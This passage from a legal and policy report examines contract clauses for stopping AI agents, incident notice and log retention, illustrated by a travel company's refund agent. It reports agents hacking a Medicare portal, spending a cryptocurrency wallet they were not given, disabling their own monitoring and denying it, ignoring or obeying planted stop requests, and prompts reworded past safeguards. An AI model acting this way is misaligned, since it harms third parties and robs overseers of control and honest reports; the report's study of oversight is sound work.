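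Compliance varied widely from these averages, depending on the model and the task. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 11.7% of the command-line tests but only 0.9% of the software repairs, while Fable 5 almost always complied in both. Some models carried on even after verifying the request, and their output gave finishing the work as the reason.

In a smaller set of tests without signatures, Fable 5's failure rate on the command-line tasks rose from zero to 23%, and Qwen's rose to 47.5%. In 77% of the failures without signatures, the model continued without refusing, so a monitor that detects only refusals would miss most of them.

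A model can also obey stop requests that it should ignore. Biyani and colleagues hid fake stop requests in files that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen obeyed none. If the travel company trained its agent to obey every stop message, an attacker could shut down the refund service by putting one in a complaint email. The signed order in the sample clause reduces that risk.

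A provider therefore could not honestly warrant that its model will always stop. Even if a model passed 300 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. Qwen's results also show that success on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

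A provider could instead warrant a test result. For example, it could promise that a named version stopped after at least 99% of signed requests in an agreed set of refund sessions, and that it will repeat the test before each update. The travel company could supply old sessions for this, because Biyani and colleagues' method works on any recording of an agent. A provider can promise much more about its own servers, where it can refuse requests from an account whatever the model does.

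### Limits enforced by software

A contract normally makes a party pay after it breaks a promise. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes software that blocks a forbidden action before it happens. The parties write their limits in a formal language and run the agent inside a program called the Airlock, which controls all the agent's tools. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the limits. The Airlock checks the proof and, if it is wrong, blocks the action and sends the agent the reason.

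In an example travel contract, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock also holds a €300 fee. It pays the agency when the agent proves that the bookings are confirmed and the visa granted, and returns the money to the family if the visa is refused or 30 days pass. If an attacker emails the agent instructions to send the passport elsewhere, the Airlock blocks the action without having to detect the attack.

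For the refund agent, the limits could be

*total refunds tonight* ≤ $20,000, and *refund* ≤ *amount due* for every booking

An agent that misread a fare rule could not prove that a used ticket was due a refund, so the payment would not go out. Blocking the payment is far better for the travel company than a claim for damages capped at $600,000.

However, someone has to translate the fare rules into the formal language, and the software will enforce a mistranslation as strictly as a correct translation. When a rule needs judgement, the parties appoint an "expert", which can be an AI model with fixed instructions, and treat its verdict as true. If that model misreads the fare rules, the wrong refund passes the check. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the limits hold even for a malicious agent, but only if the proof checker, the Airlock and the descriptions of the tools are correct. They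 have so far developed the system for one agent under one contract.

The travel company doesn't need proofs for its most valuable limit, because ordinary payment software can block refunds above $20,000 a night. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that conventional rule checkers can enforce only rules simple enough to decide on the spot, but a spending limit is one of those rules. Proofs are more useful when two parties don't trust each other, as with the family and the travel agency, or when the limits depend on many facts at once.

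### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on stopping AI systems, but most of them do not apply yet. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk AI system must build it so that a human overseer can bring it to a halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend its use of such a system if it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

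The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so an agent that refunds air tickets is probably outside it.

Perez notes that even where the Act applies, it does not specify who may order a stop, on what evidence, or when the system may restart. The companies can settle these points between themselves by contract, as the sample clause does.

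The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which let the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. Such orders are useful against a model that is dangerous for everyone, but too broad for stopping one company's refund agent.

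Few other laws go as far. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. The United States has no comparable federal law; the order that took Fable 5 offline was an export control. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to maintain the ability to cut off access and shut systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so.

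A legal duty to stop an agent is not enough if nobody has built a way to stop it. Perez used two AI models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. For most systems, legal authority was missing. But in 30 of the 35 cases where an autonomous system could have been stopped and no means existed, the missing means was technical. Most of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about agents that handle refunds.

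## A duty to report incidents

A company can order an agent stopped only once it knows something is wrong. The provider and the deployer learn of faults in different ways, and either may know of one for weeks before the other does. A notice clause requires whichever finds out first to tell the other.

Suppose a model misreads a rare fare rule once in every 100,000 refund requests. A travel company that handles 2,000 requests a day would see the error about once every 50 days and may dismiss it as a one-off. If the provider's customers together send 10 million such requests a day, the same error happens 100 times a day. However, the provider sees only the model's command to pay, which looks the same whether or not the traveller was due a refund, while the travel company sees the payment go out and receives the complaints.

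### Notice duties in current terms

Anthropic requires a customer to report promptly if it believes that someone has compromised its account, or that the account is under an attack that may harm Anthropic's services. This duty does not cover a misread fare rule. It probably does not cover a hidden instruction in a complaint email either, because the instruction harms the travel company and not Anthropic's services. If Anthropic asks reasonable questions about whether the customer follows the usage policy, the customer must also answer them.

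The provider's main duty to notify is in the data processing addendum, the part of the contract that covers personal data. In the addendum in force since January 2026, OpenAI (2025) promises to tell the customer of a personal data breach "without undue delay after becoming aware" of it. The wording follows the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The addendum doesn't set a deadline in hours or list what the notice must contain.

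The addendum defines a breach as a security failure that exposes, alters or destroys personal data OpenAI or its subcontractors process for the customer. OpenAI would have to report it if a hacker copied the travel company's booking records from OpenAI's servers, but if the refund agent sent one traveller's records to another, OpenAI could argue that its security had not failed.

Neither Anthropic's commercial terms nor OpenAI's addendum requires the provider to tell customers about dangerous behaviour it has found elsewhere. Suppose the provider's engineers learn on Monday, from another customer's complaint, that the April version of the model approves refunds on used tickets. They could work on a fix all week without warning anyone. If the travel company's agent then paid out $4 million on Thursday night, the company could not claim that the provider had broken a duty to warn it.

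OpenAI has begun to publish such findings voluntarily. In September 2026 it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that the company is also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. Customers can read the published reports, but a voluntary framework gives them no right to a warning about the model they use.

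### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. While researching medical spending, its assigned task, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then hacked the portal early on 19 June, Australian time, and took both public and non-public data.

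OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and test runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and found the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email.

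OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Kwon said OpenAI had learned that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach on its own. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that, according to Kwon, staff chose the inbox because they saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. Kwon said going directly to government officials would have been more appropriate.

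OpenAI's standard terms did not require this notice. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the incidents occurred during internal training and evaluation, so no customer had deployed the agent, and Services Australia was a third party. Even if the agency had also been a customer, the addendum would not have required notice, because it covers data that a customer gives OpenAI to process, and the agent took this data from the agency's own server.

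A 72-hour deadline running from 12 August would have brought the notice forward by 26 days. It would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach, or the nine days the news took to pass through the Australian government.

Discovery was also slow in other cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page as of 16 October 2026. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The four newest incidents on the page all happened in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September.

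In one case that OpenAI rated critical, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to complete a task. OpenAI discovered this in September.

These 19 cases show that a duty to report known incidents achieves little if nobody is looking for them. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations. It was spending over $500,000 a day on computing to review its old records, and few deployers could afford such a review. The cases cannot show how often agents misbehave, because OpenAI chose which ones to publish and could publish only what it had found.

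### What a notice clause must fix

The travel company and its provider could agree to these terms:

1. The travel company will report any day on which the agent pays out more than $10,000 without authority, and any case in which it shows a traveller's records to someone else.
2. The provider will report any behaviour that could cause such harm in a model version the travel company uses, once its staff have reproduced the behaviour or started work on an urgent fix.
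3. The clock starts when anyone working on security, safety or customer support for either company learns of the incident. If an automated monitor raises an alert and nobody examines it, the clock starts 24 hours after the alert.
4. The first notice is due within 24 hours, a fuller one within 72 hours and a final account within 30 days.
5. The first notice will give the model version, the dates, what the agent did and any step that would limit the harm. It may leave the cause open.
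6. The sender will phone and email a team that works day and night. If nobody acknowledges the notice within an hour, the sender will call a second named contact.
7. A company that gives notice late will pay $25,000 for each day of delay, up to $1 million. The general liability cap does not apply to this sum.

The two companies need different definitions of an incident. The travel company can count wrong payments, but the provider may find a fault before it has cost anyone money, which is when a warning is most useful. If the contract relied on the provider's own severity ratings, the provider could avoid giving notice by rating a fault as minor. Urgent engineering work is harder to disguise, so it would be a more reliable trigger for notice. A much broader definition, such as "any unexpected output", would produce so many notices that customers would stop reading them.

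The clause also has to specify whose knowledge starts the reporting deadline, because news can take days to reach a company's lawyers. The GDPR gives a firm 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator after learning of it. Twitter's American company, which processed data for its Irish subsidiary, had assessed a bug as a likely privacy breach by 3 January 2019. The data protection officer heard about it on 7 January, and the Irish company reported the breach the next day. Ireland's regulator decided that the Irish company should have known by 3 January and fined it €450,000.

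Staged deadlines deal with the problem Kwon described, because the sender can give a warning before it finishes investigating. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, uses similar stages for important services: an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

Who receives notices matters even under ordinary terms. Anthropic's notices take effect when they are received at the address the customer provided, probably even if nobody has opened the email. A travel company that gave the address of an employee who has since left could miss a warning that Anthropic properly sent.

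### Why companies stay silent

An incident notice can be used against the company that sends it. If the provider writes that its April version approves refunds on used tickets, it gives the travel company evidence for a claim and competitors a selling point. If the travel company reports that its agent leaked booking records, it may give Anthropic grounds to suspend its access for breaking privacy law. That report mostly benefits the provider's other customers, because the provider can then fix their agents.

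Suppose a warning would cost the provider $300,000 in lost business. The sample clause caps late payments at $1 million, so the provider gains by staying silent unless the travel company has at least a 30% chance of proving that the provider knew. If the warning would also give the travel company the proof it needs for a $600,000 claim, the cost of warning rises to $900,000 and the threshold to 90%. The travel company cannot see what the provider's engineers know, so its chance of proof may be well below either figure. The provider's duty is therefore much weaker on the four-part test than the travel company's, because the incidents the travel company must report leave traces in payment records and complaints.

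Confidentiality clauses give the provider another reason not to report an incident. Anthropic may share a customer's inputs and outputs only with its own staff and advisers who need them, or where the law requires it, so it could not send the travel company another customer's failed refund requests. But the restriction does not cover information that Anthropic develops independently. If its engineers reproduced the fault with invented bookings, they could describe the result to everyone.

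Providers also have a legitimate reason to delay some warnings. Attackers can learn from a notice that explains how a hidden instruction fools a model, and a message to thousands of customers will not stay secret. Providers can often avoid this problem by describing a precaution in the first notice and leaving out the method. For example, a provider could advise customers to limit unsupervised payments to $50 until it releases a fix.

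Protected reporting is meant to give people less reason to stay silent about incidents. NASA has collected confidential aviation safety reports since 1976, and removes names before it shares them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the US aviation regulator. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

The travel company and the provider could write a version of this into their contract. They would agree that a notice is not an admission of fault, that neither may use it as evidence against the other, and that it does not by itself justify suspending the service. Each could still prove its claim from other records. In the example, these terms would bring the necessary chance of proof back down to 30%. However, only legislation can protect a notice from travellers who sue over leaked records, because they have not agreed to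 these terms and a court could order either company to hand the notices over.

Employees can reveal what a company has not reported, if the law protects them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, bars developers from punishing employees who handle serious safety incidents for warning the authorities about catastrophic dangers. It does not protect an engineer who tells the travel company about a misread fare rule.

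### Whether companies meet deadlines

Data-breach notification gives the longest record of how companies treat such duties. The security firm Redscan examined 182 breach reports that British companies filed with the country's data protection regulator in the year to April 2018, just before the GDPR's 72-hour deadline took effect. The companies took an average of 60 days to discover a breach and another 21 to report it. OpenAI took a similar time over the Medicare portal, recording the breach after 54 days and giving notice 29 days later.

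A deadline does not guarantee prompt notice. Booking.com learned on 13 January 2019 that criminals had obtained the data of more than 4,000 customers by deceiving hotel staff. It told the Dutch regulator on 7 February, 22 days late, and paid a fine of €475,000. Cases like this cannot show what share of companies comply, because regulators mostly learn that a report is late when the company eventually makes it, and companies that never report may be missing from the figures.

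Notice seems to help somewhat even without a fixed deadline. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared American states before and after they passed breach-notification laws, and estimated that the laws cut identity theft from breaches by about 6%. Most of those laws required notice without unreasonable delay rather than within a set number of days. People who know that a thief has their card details can cancel the card. Similarly, a travel company that knows about a faulty model can lower its refund limit.

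A contract should account for the time it takes to discover an incident as well as the time it takes to report it. Making the provider pay for late reports gives it a reason to report faster, but can also discourage it from looking for faults, since the clock starts only when it knows about one. This is why the sample clause counts unexamined alerts as knowledge. The parties could also require the provider to run agreed checks every week, though any dispute would depend on records of what the checks found and when.

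### Laws that require reports

The main AI laws require reports of much more serious events than a bad night of refunds.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days, with 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | National authority | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
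| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The same kinds of harm | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a body such as the police in the 24-hour case | Since 1 January 2026 |
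| New York's RAISE Act | Incidents much like California's | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
| GDPR | Breach of personal data | 72 hours for the regulator | The regulator, and the people affected if the risk to them is high | Since May 2018 |

For general-purpose models, the EU's voluntary code of practice turns "without undue delay" into deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code.

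The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will require providers and deployers to share some information. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authority. A provider that finds its system does not meet the Act's requirements must correct it and, where applicable, inform deployers. But the Act's "provider" may be an integrator rather than the model's provider, and the refund agent is probably not high-risk anyway.

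The other AI reporting duties require reports only to public authorities. If a general-purpose model caused a serious incident at one company, the model's developer would have to tell the AI Office but not its other customers. California and New York likewise require reports to a public office. California's office will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027, but this will be too late and too general to help a travel company decide whether to switch off its agent immediately. The GDPR does more for deployers, because it requires a firm that processes personal data for another firm to tell that firm about a breach, but it doesn't cover incidents that involve no personal data.

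The travel company lost $4 million in wrong refunds and $2 million in claims over leaked records, far below California's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Medicare breach would probably not have required a report in California either, since nobody was hurt and the model is not known to have deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. Data-breach laws generally require the organisation that held the data to report a breach, but Services Australia did not know that anyone had broken in.

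Australia may make AI incident reporting mandatory. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes a government review that asked ministers to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November 2026, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that these create no reporting duty and set no start date. The government also plans a dedicated AI regulator and significant penalties, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both told a parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

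A law that required notice to deployers as well as to the state would also affect existing contracts, because Anthropic already promises its customers that it will obey the laws that apply to its service. If such a law covered the misread fare rule and Anthropic did not notify the travel company, the company could sue for breach of contract, subject to the usual cap of $600,000.

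## A duty to keep and share logs

A log is an automatic record of what a system did and when. Without one, the travel company could not prove that the provider cut off its agent late, or that the provider knew about a fault a week before giving notice. It also could not tell which of several possible causes made the agent fail.

### The records and who holds them

To explain a wrong refund, an investigator has to trace it from the text the agent received to the money leaving the account. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls the record of these steps "decision–action lineage", and says it should include an entry for every handoff between agents. The book distinguishes the model's output, the agent's decision and the action, which matters when, for example, the model's output calls for a refund but the payment software rejects it.

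| Record | Who usually holds it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, and the emails, files and web pages the agent read | Deployer; the provider may have a temporary copy | Whether the deployer gave a bad instruction or an attacker hid one |
| Model version and settings behind each answer | Provider; the deployer may see only a version name | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
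| Tool calls and their results | Deployer | What the agent did, and in what order |
| Permissions and spending limits at the time | Deployer | Whether the agent had more access than it needed |
| Human approvals | Deployer | Who approved a payment, and what they saw |
| Safety-filter decisions | Provider | Whether a filter flagged or missed an attack |
| Tests before release | Provider | Whether the provider did the checks it promised |

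If an integrator runs the agent, it holds most of the deployer's records, and the deployer needs a contractual right to them.

Some of these records are easy to lose. A settings page usually shows today's spending limit but not last month's, so the deployer has to record every change. The model that responds may also differ from the one the deployer requested. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

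### How one missing record hides the cause

Suppose the travel company has negotiated a contract under which the provider pays for refunds caused by the model misreading a fare rule, but not for those caused by an attacker. The agent checked the rule on the airline's web page before each refund. The company's log contains the page's address, the refund command and the payment, but not the page text the agent received.

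The next morning, the page states the rule correctly. Either the page was correct all night and the model misread it, or someone added a hidden instruction and removed it before morning. The company's records all fit both explanations. If the arbitrator finds them equally likely, the company loses its $4 million claim, because a claimant usually has to show that its account is more likely true than not.

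With the text, the company could have sent the same requests to the model 100 times, with and without any suspicious sentence. If the provider still offered the March version, the company could have repeated the test on it to see whether the April update was responsible.

The provider might still have the text, because the page was part of the request. By default, OpenAI keeps monitoring logs, which include prompts, responses and the results of its automated classifiers, for up to 30 days. It keeps them longer if the law requires it or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. If the deployer uses OpenAI's dedicated interface for agents, OpenAI also stores data from that interface until the customer deletes it. Its basic chat interface normally stores nothing beyond the monitoring logs.

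Thirty days is long enough to discover a $4 million loss that appears in the next day's accounts, but may be too short to discover a slow leak of booking records. The British companies that Redscan studied took an average of 60 days to discover a breach.

Cancelling the contract can also destroy evidence. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, OpenAI deletes all of a customer's content within 30 days of termination, unless the law requires OpenAI to keep it or the customer has agreed otherwise in writing. A travel company that wants to cancel after its agent fails should first get a written promise to preserve the records.

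### Zero data retention and Covered Models

Many deployers would prefer the provider to keep no logs. A refund agent's logs contain names, itineraries and complaints, and each extra copy adds to the risk of a leak. Privacy law also limits how long a company may keep personal data without a good reason.

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not keep prompts or responses after it has processed a request, so it has no copy to share as evidence. In the example, nobody could then recover the text of the airline's page. OpenAI offers ZDR only to customers it approves, and customers that want their data stored outside the United States have to adopt ZDR or a similar control.

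Anthropic overrides its zero data retention (ZDR) promises for Covered Models, which are more capable and pose greater risks if misused. Customers agree that Anthropic may retain and review their inputs, outputs and other usage data for these models, despite any earlier promise. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for at least 30 days, even when customers use the model through another company's cloud.

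Anthropic retains conversations because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who rewords the same prompt hundreds of times until one version gets past the safeguards. Anthropic's staff cannot normally read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

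Customers objected to the policy. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that companies such as Microsoft restricted their internal use of the models, and that financial, healthcare and legal firms could not adopt them. In September, Anthropic announced a new system, described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Automated monitoring continues, but customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review the content. The Stack notes that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

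Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Until then, eligible customers can use zero data retention (ZDR) with the Fable models for "their own internal business applications". This wording may exclude a refund agent that deals with the public. Anthropic can also withdraw the option.

OpenAI announced a similar system in August. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI will see only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and decides whether to share the content behind it. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a customer for a particular model, with written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

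Both systems leave the most revealing records with the deployer. This is good for travellers' privacy, but the provider cannot check the deployer's account of what the agent received. A travel company whose own instruction caused the wrong refunds could delete the instruction and blame the model.

### What deployers get in return

Deployers get little access to the provider's records. OpenAI's agreement entitles a customer to a copy of the latest independent audit reports on OpenAI's security, at most once a year. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) also allows the customer one audit or inspection a year, at the customer's expense, to the extent that data protection law requires it. The audit or inspection must be necessary to confirm that OpenAI handles personal data as the addendum requires. Where the law allows, OpenAI can provide a summary of its audit reports instead.

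Such a report might show that OpenAI controls who can access its systems, but not how a safety filter classified the travel company's requests on the night of the refunds or which tests the April version had failed. Neither clause gives the customer a right to those records. Anthropic offers eligible organisations audit logs of access to their retained data. These logs help with privacy but don't explain why a model paid a refund.

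OpenAI requires its suppliers to create and retain audit records for all the systems and networks they use to deliver a service. Its promise to customers is narrower: *OSA Security Measures* provides for an audit trail of requests to access stored data.

Providers have good reasons to withhold some records. An attacker who knew which requests a filter had flagged could write requests that the filter would miss, and release tests may reveal trade secrets. An independent examiner could read such records and report only what they show about the cause of the failure.

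### A sample log clause

The travel company and its provider could agree to these terms:

1. For each refund request, the travel company will record everything the agent received, every command and its result, the permissions and limits in force, and any human approval. The provider will record the exact model version, its settings and every safety-filter decision. Both will use the same reference number.
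2. Each company will store its records where the agent cannot change or delete them, and will send the other a digital fingerprint of each record within a minute.
3. Both will keep the records for 12 months. After an incident notice, they will keep all related records until any dispute ends, even if the contract has ended.
4. Within five working days of a notice, each company will give the other its records of the affected requests, with travellers' names removed.
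5. If a company considers a record too sensitive to share, an examiner whom both companies chose at signing will inspect it and report only on the cause. The examiner may rerun requests on the model version involved, which the provider will keep for 12 months after retiring it.
6. If a company cannot produce a record it promised to keep, the arbitrator will assume that the record would have supported the other company. This does not apply if the company reported the gap before anyone knew of the incident.

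A digital fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a record. Changing one letter of the record changes the code. If the travel company mixes in a secret random number first, nobody can work out the text from the code. The provider can later use the code to check that the company has not altered the record, without holding a readable copy of travellers' data.

An agent may also interfere with its logs. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied doing so. When PocketOS's agent deleted a storage volume, the backups were lost, and any logs on the volume would have been lost too. The company that runs an agent should therefore not keep the only copy of its logs where the agent can reach it. The other company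 or an outside storage firm should hold a second copy, or at least the logs' fingerprints.

The rule on missing records removes the incentive to lose them. Suppose a filter log would prove that the provider broke the contract and owes $2 million under a negotiated cap. Without the log, the travel company has a 30% chance of winning, so the provider expects to pay $600,000. Losing the log would therefore save the provider an expected $1.4 million, and a fixed penalty would have to be at least that large to deter it. If the arbitrator assumes that the missing log would have proved the breach, the provider pays $2 million either way. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive uses a similar presumption when a defendant withholds evidence from an injured person.

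The exception protects a company whose log storage failed by accident, but only if the company reported the failure before it could have had a reason to hide the logs.

### The clause on the four-part test

The parties can define this duty by listing the records it covers. The term "safety-filter decision" needs the most careful definition, because a provider may run several filters and change them often.

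A breach is hard to detect before an incident because the companies don't notice a missing record until they need it. To find missing records earlier, they can ask each other for 60 randomly chosen records every month. If 5% of the records are missing, the chance that the sample includes at least one missing record is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%.

A breach of the duty to keep and share logs is unusually easy to prove, because a company that cannot produce a promised record has broken its promise. A false record is much harder to detect. Digital fingerprints reveal whether an entry was changed later, but not whether it was misleading from the start, as when an employee approved a request without reading it.

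The travel company handles 2,000 requests a day, or 730,000 a year. If each record takes up 100 kilobytes, a year's logs take up 73 gigabytes and cost a few dollars a month to store. Keeping old model versions available costs far more, so a provider would probably charge for it or agree only for versions that many customers had used. For the travel company, the main drawback of keeping logs is the risk that someone steals them. It can reduce that risk by encrypting the logs and storing names separately.

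### When liability depends on the record

Once payments depend on logs, both companies have a reason to influence what the logs contain. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) studies this problem for an AI system that acts as a doctor. The paper's model centres on the legally usable record, which consists of the inputs, logs, warnings, prescriptions, follow-up instructions and outcomes that a court, contract, insurer or regulator can use to assign responsibility.

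A patient may get worse because the AI erred, because the patient did not follow the treatment, or because the disease progressed. Strong liability for the AI's errors gives everyone the right incentives if the record separates these causes. If the record is too coarse to do that, there may be no rule that gives everyone the right incentives, because a payment large enough to make those responsible for the AI careful also compensates patients for harm caused by their own neglect, which nobody can see.

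The travel company is in much the same position as the patient. If no one can tell from the logs whether the agent misread a fare rule or the travel company supervised it carelessly, each dollar the provider pays also reduces the travel company's reason to supervise. This is why no split of the loss worked in the earlier example. With better logs, the parties can base payment on what each of them did.

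Both sides often contribute to a failure. Chan argues that the record should then support a score of marginal responsibility rather than a judgement about which cause was most likely. Suppose the model misread a fare rule on a night when the travel company had no refund limit. A correct reading would have prevented the whole $4 million loss, and a $20,000 limit would have prevented $3.98 million of it. An investigator who had to name one cause might choose the misreading and excuse the travel company entirely. If the investigator instead asked how much each company's care would have reduced the loss, both failures would count heavily.

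Chan finds that the best liability rule depends on what the record can distinguish. It may be no liability, strict liability, negligence, a safe harbour for parties that meet set conditions, comparative fault, or a warranty with continuously varying payments. The parties to a contract should therefore agree on the logs before they negotiate who pays for what.

Chan also examines "algorithmic defensive design", in which developers design the record that their future liability depends on. A provider could train its model to attach a warning to every refund, telling staff to check the fare rules. The log of any wrong refund would then show that the travel company had ignored a warning. But staff who received 2,000 identical warnings a day couldn't tell from them which refunds to check. The contract could say that a warning counts only if the model attaches it to fewer than 1% of requests, which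 would mean fewer than 20 warnings a day.

Liability can change a developer's design even when it falls on the user. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) models a physician who decides whether to consult an AI system that may be less accurate for a disadvantaged group of patients. As liability rises, the physician at first uses the system less for that group, then more as the developer invests in reducing the gap or switches to a design equally accurate for both groups. A rule that requires equal accuracy can harm both groups because it distorts the developer's investment.

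These are theoretical models of medicine, where a patient has little control over what the AI records. A deployer like the travel company, however, keeps most of its agent's logs and could design them to protect itself.

### Logging rules in the EU

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Engineers have to build this capability into the system, as the privacy blog datenschutz notizen explains. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Deployers must also keep logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

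These duties take effect at the same time as the Act's other high-risk rules, on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

Both retention duties cover only logs under the company's own control. Under zero data retention, the provider keeps no prompts or responses, so a deployer that wants those records must save them itself. An integrator that sells a hiring agent, which is high-risk, could not meet the six-month minimum by relying on the copy OpenAI keeps for 30 days by default.

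The Act also lets authorities request a provider's logs, but does not give deployers a general right to see them. The refund agent is probably not high-risk in any case, so the travel company would have to negotiate for everything in the sample clause.

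## Service credits in cloud contracts

Cloud companies rarely promise to share logs, but most promise a level of uptime (the share of time a service works) and give customers a credit when they miss it. Their experience is the best evidence of what happens when standard contracts include a measurable duty.

### How an uptime promise works

AWS's database service DynamoDB has fairly typical terms. In the *Amazon DynamoDB Service Level Agreement* (2025), AWS promises "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep the service available for 99.99% of each month. To measure availability, AWS calculates the percentage of the customer's requests in each five-minute interval that did not fail with one of two error codes, then averages these percentages over the month. An interval with no requests counts as fully available.

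Microsoft warns in *How to read a service-level agreement (SLA)* that the same outage can produce different uptime percentages under different calculation methods. AWS and Google, which both sell access to AI models, use different methods in their SLAs. The *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), which covers AWS's model service, averages five-minute intervals, as DynamoDB's SLA does. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* counts a minute as downtime only if more than 5% of requests fail and the problem lasts at least five minutes.

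If 4% of requests fail throughout a 30-day month, AWS's method gives an uptime of 96% and a 25% credit, while Google's gives 100% and no credit. If instead 6% of requests fail on one day and none fail on the other days, Google counts the whole day as downtime and owes a 25% credit. AWS's average falls only to 99.8%, so AWS owes a 10% credit.

SLAs also exclude many outages. AWS doesn't count failures caused by events outside its reasonable control, by the customer's own software, or by AWS suspending the customer's account. The exclusion for suspensions helps safety because a provider owes no credits for cutting off a dangerous agent. The *Service Level Agreement for Microsoft Online Services* (2025) lists government action among the causes outside Microsoft's control. Under terms like these, customers would have received no credits when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 on the US government's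 order.

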